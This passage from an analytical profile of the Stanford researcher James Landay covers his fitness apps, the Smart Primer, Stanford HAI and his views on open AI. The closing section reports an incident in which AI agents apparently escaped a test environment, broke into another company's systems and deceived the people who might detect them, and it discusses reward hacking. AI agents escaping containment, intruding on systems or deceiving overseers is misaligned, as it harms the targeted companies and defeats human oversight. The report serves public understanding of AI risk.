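Other devices tracked exercise through the day before UbiFit. Consolvo and colleagues list pedometers, a Nokia phone that detected walking and running, and the SenseWear armband, which estimated calories, steps and sleep. Their contribution was to recognize several kinds of exercise in daily life with one worn device, and to show the result where people would see it each time they picked up their phones.

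The first Fitbit also displayed a flower that grew with the wearer's activity. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't establish that Fitbit's designers knew of UbiFit, so calling UbiFit a "precursor" is justified only if the word means an earlier system with similar ideas.

### From Washington to Stanford

At Washington, Landay also founded DUB (Design. Use. Build.), a grassroots alliance of researchers from several departments who study how people use technology. UbiFit, for example, had DUB members from both the Information School and the computer science department among its authors. In Stanford HAI's account, Landay says that DUB brought new hiring in four departments, grew to over a hundred people and arguably made Washington's HCI program one of the top two in the world. The ranking is his own judgment, but the ACM's 2011 citation, a more independent source, names the communities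 he built as his most lasting legacy.

Landay spent a sabbatical at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and taught for a semester at Tsinghua University, according to a speaker biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival. He founded and co-directed the World Lab, a joint research and teaching program with Tsinghua. He probably chose health, education and the environment as the subjects of his later research during this sabbatical, a few years before 2014. He then spent a year as a professor of information science at Cornell Tech before joining Stanford.

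Two of his Stanford projects directly continue the Seattle work. With the engineer Sarah Billington, he studies how a building's light, materials and images affect the people inside, and whether changing the lighting or sound can reduce stress. He and Billington have also started a lab with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the medical professor Arnold Milstein to study whether sensors can help older people stay at home longer without giving up their privacy, the problem the Intel lab worked on twenty years earlier.

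### WhoIsZuki

UbiFit's garden reset every week, and such an app may lose its appeal over time. WhoIsZuki, a phone app that Elizabeth Murnane, Landay and colleagues presented in 2020, adds a story. According to the Stanford HCI Group, flowers still represent completed activities, but users who meet their goals also unlock the next chapter, and its artwork becomes the phone's wallpaper and lock screen.

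In a three-week pilot with 16 people, one group could earn a new chapter each week while the other saw the same story repeat. The first group stayed more engaged, according to Stanford HAI. Both groups had the flowers, the goals and the artwork, which made this a better comparison than an app against no app. But more engagement with the app doesn't necessarily mean more exercise, and three weeks is too short to show whether a story holds people's interest for longer than a garden.

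The team therefore planned a longer trial, outlined in *WhoIsZuki* (Yao and Zhao, 2019). It would begin with two weeks of measurement, followed by 16 weeks with the app, including 13 for the chapters and three for people who needed to repeat one. About 40 people took part. In an interim report by the Stanford HCI Group (2020), people with new chapters again said they were more absorbed in the story. The researchers had not yet analyzed the activity data from participants' phones or checked whether the app had recorded exercise properly, a problem that UbiFit's users had corrected by hand. Murnane, Landay and colleagues later published the trial as *Narrative-Based Visual Feedback to Encourage Sustained Physical Activity*, which the Empower Lab at Dartmouth lists among its papers.

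### The Smart Primer

Landay has also used stories for teaching. The Smart Primer is inspired by Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which a girl owns an electronic book that teaches her through a tale about her own life. To build such a book, designers need software that can estimate what a child knows and choose what to teach next, and a story that adapts to the child.

Landay's group has tested the first of these. Sherry Ruan, Allen Nie, Landay and colleagues built a program that teaches children the concept of volume through a story. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2024) describes how the program learned by trial and error which kind of help to offer at each point. In both of their studies, the children who scored lowest on a test beforehand benefited most. If that holds up in ordinary classrooms, it would matter a good deal,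 because these children most need individual teaching and may not get it.

The studies tested adaptive help within a story, but they did not test stories written around each child's life. Generative AI now makes such stories and their pictures possible. In 2024, however, after ten years of work on the Primer, Landay told Stanford HAI that a deeply personalized version would take another five to ten years.

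## Stanford HAI and Landay's views on AI

Landay founded Stanford HAI in 2019 with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Chris Manning and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. Landay says they expected AI to change all of society and wanted lawyers, doctors, economists and artists to help shape it alongside computer scientists. He insisted on putting "human-centered", a term from HCI, in the institute's name.

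### Landay's posts and the 2026 merger

Landay was vice director before HAI made him a co-director in 2024. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page listed him as acting co-director with Li and Etchemendy, while Li was on leave from her department. Stanford HAI's notices of his press interviews give his title as co-director in January 2026 and director by April 2, so he probably became director between those dates. Some Stanford pages still list his older titles.

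In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that the statistician Emmanuel Candès had launched, and kept the HAI name. Landay stayed on as director. According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, a program for company sponsors and a record of $60 million in research grants. Stanford Data Science brought the Marlowe computing cluster, fellowships for young researchers, and research centers in fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability.

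Candès became an associate director of HAI, with a focus on computing resources. Li now advises Stanford's president on AI and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of the university. The institute awards grants, trains congressional policymakers, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI.

Landay's main reason for the merger was that problems such as improving health care require large, often sensitive datasets and the computing power to analyze them. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era*, he contrasts the traditional five-person lab with the teams of 20 to 30 he wants to support, which would include engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers. In November 2026, the page for Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) carried news of seven grants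 totaling $3.5 million. The average of $500,000 per grant would pay a team of 20 to 30 people for well under a year.

Companies cover part of HAI's costs. At Davos in January 2026, Landay told the consulting firm BCG (2026) that corporate members sponsor research and keep it grounded in the problems they meet when deploying AI. He added that real change comes from products, because only academics read research papers. This funding gives HAI a financial reason to stay on good terms with the industry it studies, but Landay has still criticized AI companies in public.

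### Human-centered AI at three levels

After HAI opened, Landay noticed that people there used "human-centered" to mean different things. He tolerated this at first, then decided the institute would be more effective with a shared definition. He settled on one in which designers consider, from the outset, a system's users, the communities it affects, and society at large.

The definition excludes some work that sounds human-centered. Landay told Stanford HAI in 2024 that an AI researcher who picks a medical topic doesn't qualify unless they consider how the work will affect doctors, patients and society. He also excluded a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after an employer has installed it. By 2026 he was asking researchers to weigh these effects from a system's first idea through its development, deployment and maintenance.

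Consider a language model that reads a patient's records and suggests diagnoses to a doctor. Each level would add something to the design:

| Level | People affected | What designers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors and nurses | A clear indication of how certain each suggestion is and which records support it; trials in working clinics |
| Communities | Patients and their families, who may never see the tool | Separate accuracy tests for groups with little training data; a way to challenge a suggestion; a say in how the developer uses medical records |
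| Society | Everyone who relies on the health system | Checks over several years on whether doctors lose diagnostic skill; clear responsibility for errors; a plan for hospitals that can't afford the tool |

A tool designed in consultation with only doctors could please them but fail some of their patients. Before development starts, patients can still help decide which data the model learns from, or whether a hospital needs it at all. After launch, the developer may be able to do little more than add a warning. Maintenance also matters because a model that worked well for one hospital's patients may do worse after an update or in another city.

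*Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a brief for companies that Landay wrote with Zhao, Ziems and two others, applies similar ideas to the models behind chatbots. The brief counts as stakeholders the workers who label training data, the people whose writing goes into it, and people affected by a model they don't use, such as a patient whose doctor consults one. It recommends that companies put someone in charge of each system for its whole life, including the decision to retire it.

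Landay's definition lists the people designers should consider but gives no rule for choosing between them. For example, the diagnostic tool might help most patients but miss more illnesses among those who speak little English. A hospital could launch it now to benefit the majority, wait in order to protect the minority, or use it only for fluent English speakers, which would avoid the extra errors but deny everyone else the service. Following Landay's process would help the hospital find the problem before launch, but the hospital would still have to choose among these options.

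Zhao and colleagues come closest to an answer when they discuss people with conflicting values. Companies often train a model on people's ratings of its responses, which can merge the raters' different values into a single standard. Zhao and colleagues favor pluralistic alignment, a group of methods for preserving those differences. A developer can train the model to reflect the range of opinion in a population, to present several perspectives, or to adopt a particular group's values when asked.

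These methods are less useful for the hospital, which has to make one decision about the launch, than for a chatbot, which can give different people different answers. Zhao and colleagues also mention deliberation within communities, which could produce such a decision, but they don't specify who decides when patients, doctors and managers disagree. Putting one person in charge makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't make the choice fair, especially if that person works for the company selling the tool.

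The brief also tells companies that human-centered AI is a competitive advantage. It includes no sales or profit figures to support this, and the argument is weakest when the people harmed are not the customers. An employer pays for hiring software, for example, but its mistakes also harm the applicants it wrongly rejects. If the software saves the employer money while turning away good applicants from one group, it may keep selling well for years. Protecting those applicants would probably take law or public pressure.

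Landay told BCG that he was still working on a design process that companies could use. A useful test would be to give similar projects to teams that use the process and teams that don't, then compare the effects on people other than the users.

### Present harms and the AGI forecast

Landay told India's *Economic Times* that he was not worried about superhuman intelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He was more concerned about harms that had already begun, which are listed in the headline of telecomlive's *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*. He was also optimistic about generative AI in health care and education, if people designed it carefully and regulated it. The interview probably predates his 2024 appointment as co-director, because telecomlive introduces him only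 as a co-founder of HAI.

He has since raised other concerns. In May 2026 he said the time left to shape AI for the public good had become "much, much shorter". The brief he co-wrote that summer covers harms that build up with repeated use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of professional skill. In August he warned about the power of the few companies that control the leading models. Most of these concerns are about how companies build AI and how people use it. He has said much less publicly about the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

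In July 2024, Landay commented in a *San Francisco Examiner* article on California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including safety testing. Stanford HAI's notice of the article doesn't record whether he supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

*Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) collected forecasts from HAI faculty in December 2025. Landay's "biggest prediction" was that there would be no AGI in 2026. He didn't define the term, so it is hard to know what result would have proved him wrong. Someone could also accept the forecast and still expect AGI in 2027, so it gives little reason to relax about the risks.

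His other forecasts are easier to check:

- **Slower progress.** Landay expected the largest models to approach a ceiling, which he called "asymptoting", because developers were running out of good training data. This was wrong for 2026, when models continued to improve rapidly. Size still helped, too. In August HAI described two Chinese models, each with more than two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as the most powerful yet available for download.
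- **AI sovereignty.** He expected more countries to seek control over the AI they depend on, either by building their own models or by running someone else's on their own computers. Events in 2026 gave them a strong reason to do so, when the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two of its models offline. Landay and three colleagues argued in July that governments should manage their dependence on others and not aim for complete self-sufficiency.
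- **A bubble.** He thought the spending on data centers looked like "a very speculative bubble". AI investment had passed $1 trillion by November 2026, according to the AI Index. The total shows that the spending continued, but it can't show whether the returns will justify it.

### The case for open research

Landay's most detailed policy argument is that universities should take over open AI research from companies. In October 2025 he, Etchemendy, Li and Manning wrote that companies were abandoning the open science that had made modern AI possible. They cited Meta's cuts to its research unit and Google DeepMind's six-month delays on publishing some papers. They acknowledged that universities lacked the computing power, data and engineers to train students for work on large models, and proposed a network of university research centers on several continents that would share staff, data and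 computers.

The history they cite supports open science more than it supports universities in particular. Some of their examples came from universities, including ImageNet, the collection of labeled images that Li helped create. But Google released TensorFlow and Facebook released PyTorch, two of the software libraries on their list, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies can clearly do open science when it suits them, so the better argument for universities is that they have less to gain from abandoning it.

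Many companies describe a model as open when they release its weights, or parameters. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, published on August 4, 2026, Landay calls this "open distribution" because outsiders can run the model but can't see how the company made it. He wants developers to meet the top level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which also covers the training code and data.

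| What an outsider can do | Closed model | Open weights | Landay's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on their own computers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the training code | No | No | Yes |
| Inspect the training data | No | No | Yes, or read a full account that others can audit |
| Retrain it to test an explanation | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Suppose a model's advice about marriage assumes American customs. A researcher with only the model's weights can document the pattern, but one who also has the training data and code can count how many of the texts came from other countries, change the mixture, train a smaller version and see whether the advice changes.

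Landay says that open weights don't reveal why a model behaves as it does. A fully open model wouldn't automatically reveal this either, though it would give researchers more material to work with. In their brief for companies, Landay and his coauthors write that researchers often can't tell whether an output reflects real reasoning or a superficial pattern.

He also argues that closed models concentrate power. A few companies decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in. The longer people use one company's model, the more of their history it holds and the harder it is to leave. Landay proposes AI that people can run themselves, personal data that they can take to a competitor, and agents whose builders, loyalties and actions outsiders can verify. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.)

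The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Landay replies that closed models are not inherently safer, since they too can fail or fall into the wrong hands, and outsiders may never find out. That is true, but a company can repair or withdraw a closed model. Landay treats the order against Anthropic as a warning that governments can suddenly cut people off from AI they rely on, though a government facing a dangerous model would want that power. Whether full openness is wise therefore depends largely on how dangerous the most capable models are, and Landay's colleagues at HAI don't all share his emphasis on that question.

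### Colleagues more worried about control

On September 16, 2026, HAI announced another *Examiner* interview with Landay, headlined "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism". "Doomerism" is a dismissive term for the belief that AI is likely to end in catastrophe. Landay responded to the latest such warnings and discussed what policymakers should do about them.

Six days later, Stanford HAI published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel with three of Landay's colleagues. The panelists discussed a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents appeared to work together, recognize that people might detect them, and try to deceive those people.

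Diyi Yang, who wrote the brief for companies with Landay, was struck by the scale. Researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model meets its stated goal by a shortcut its developers didn't intend, but in this case hundreds of agents had cooperated over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, said that groups of models can develop behavior that a single model doesn't show, and the science of such groups is only beginning.

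METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, had examined the incident and published their findings. Rob Reich, a political scientist and associate director of HAI, was most troubled by what looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because there was also no mature science to explain how the most advanced models behave.

This claim is more limited than a prediction of catastrophe, so Landay could reject doomerism and still agree with it. But the incident fits badly with the contrast he drew in the *Economic Times* between present harms and worries about superhuman intelligence. The agents didn't have to be superhuman to break into a real company's systems, so loss of control, at least on this scale, is already a present harm.

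The incident's implications for future risk depend partly on its cause. The agents may have hidden their actions because their training rewarded them for finishing a task and being caught would have stopped them. That would make the incident a large case of reward hacking, which developers might reduce with better training and monitoring. It would still be serious, because an agent that hides its mistakes is harder to correct, and a more capable one might hide them better.

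Landay and the panel agree on the need for more openness. The panelists proposed measures including independent testing, greater transparency and public oversight. Landay's call for verifiable agents addresses part of Reich's concern. But testing requires much less disclosure than Landay wants, because a company can give outside testers access to a model while keeping its weights private. METR and Redwood investigated the break-in even though OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of its leading models. Investigators would probably learn more about how hundreds of agents came to cooperate from records of what the agents did than from the training data. Someone who shares Reich's concern could therefore support mandatory outside testing and prompt incident reports but still oppose releasing the most capable models for anyone to download.
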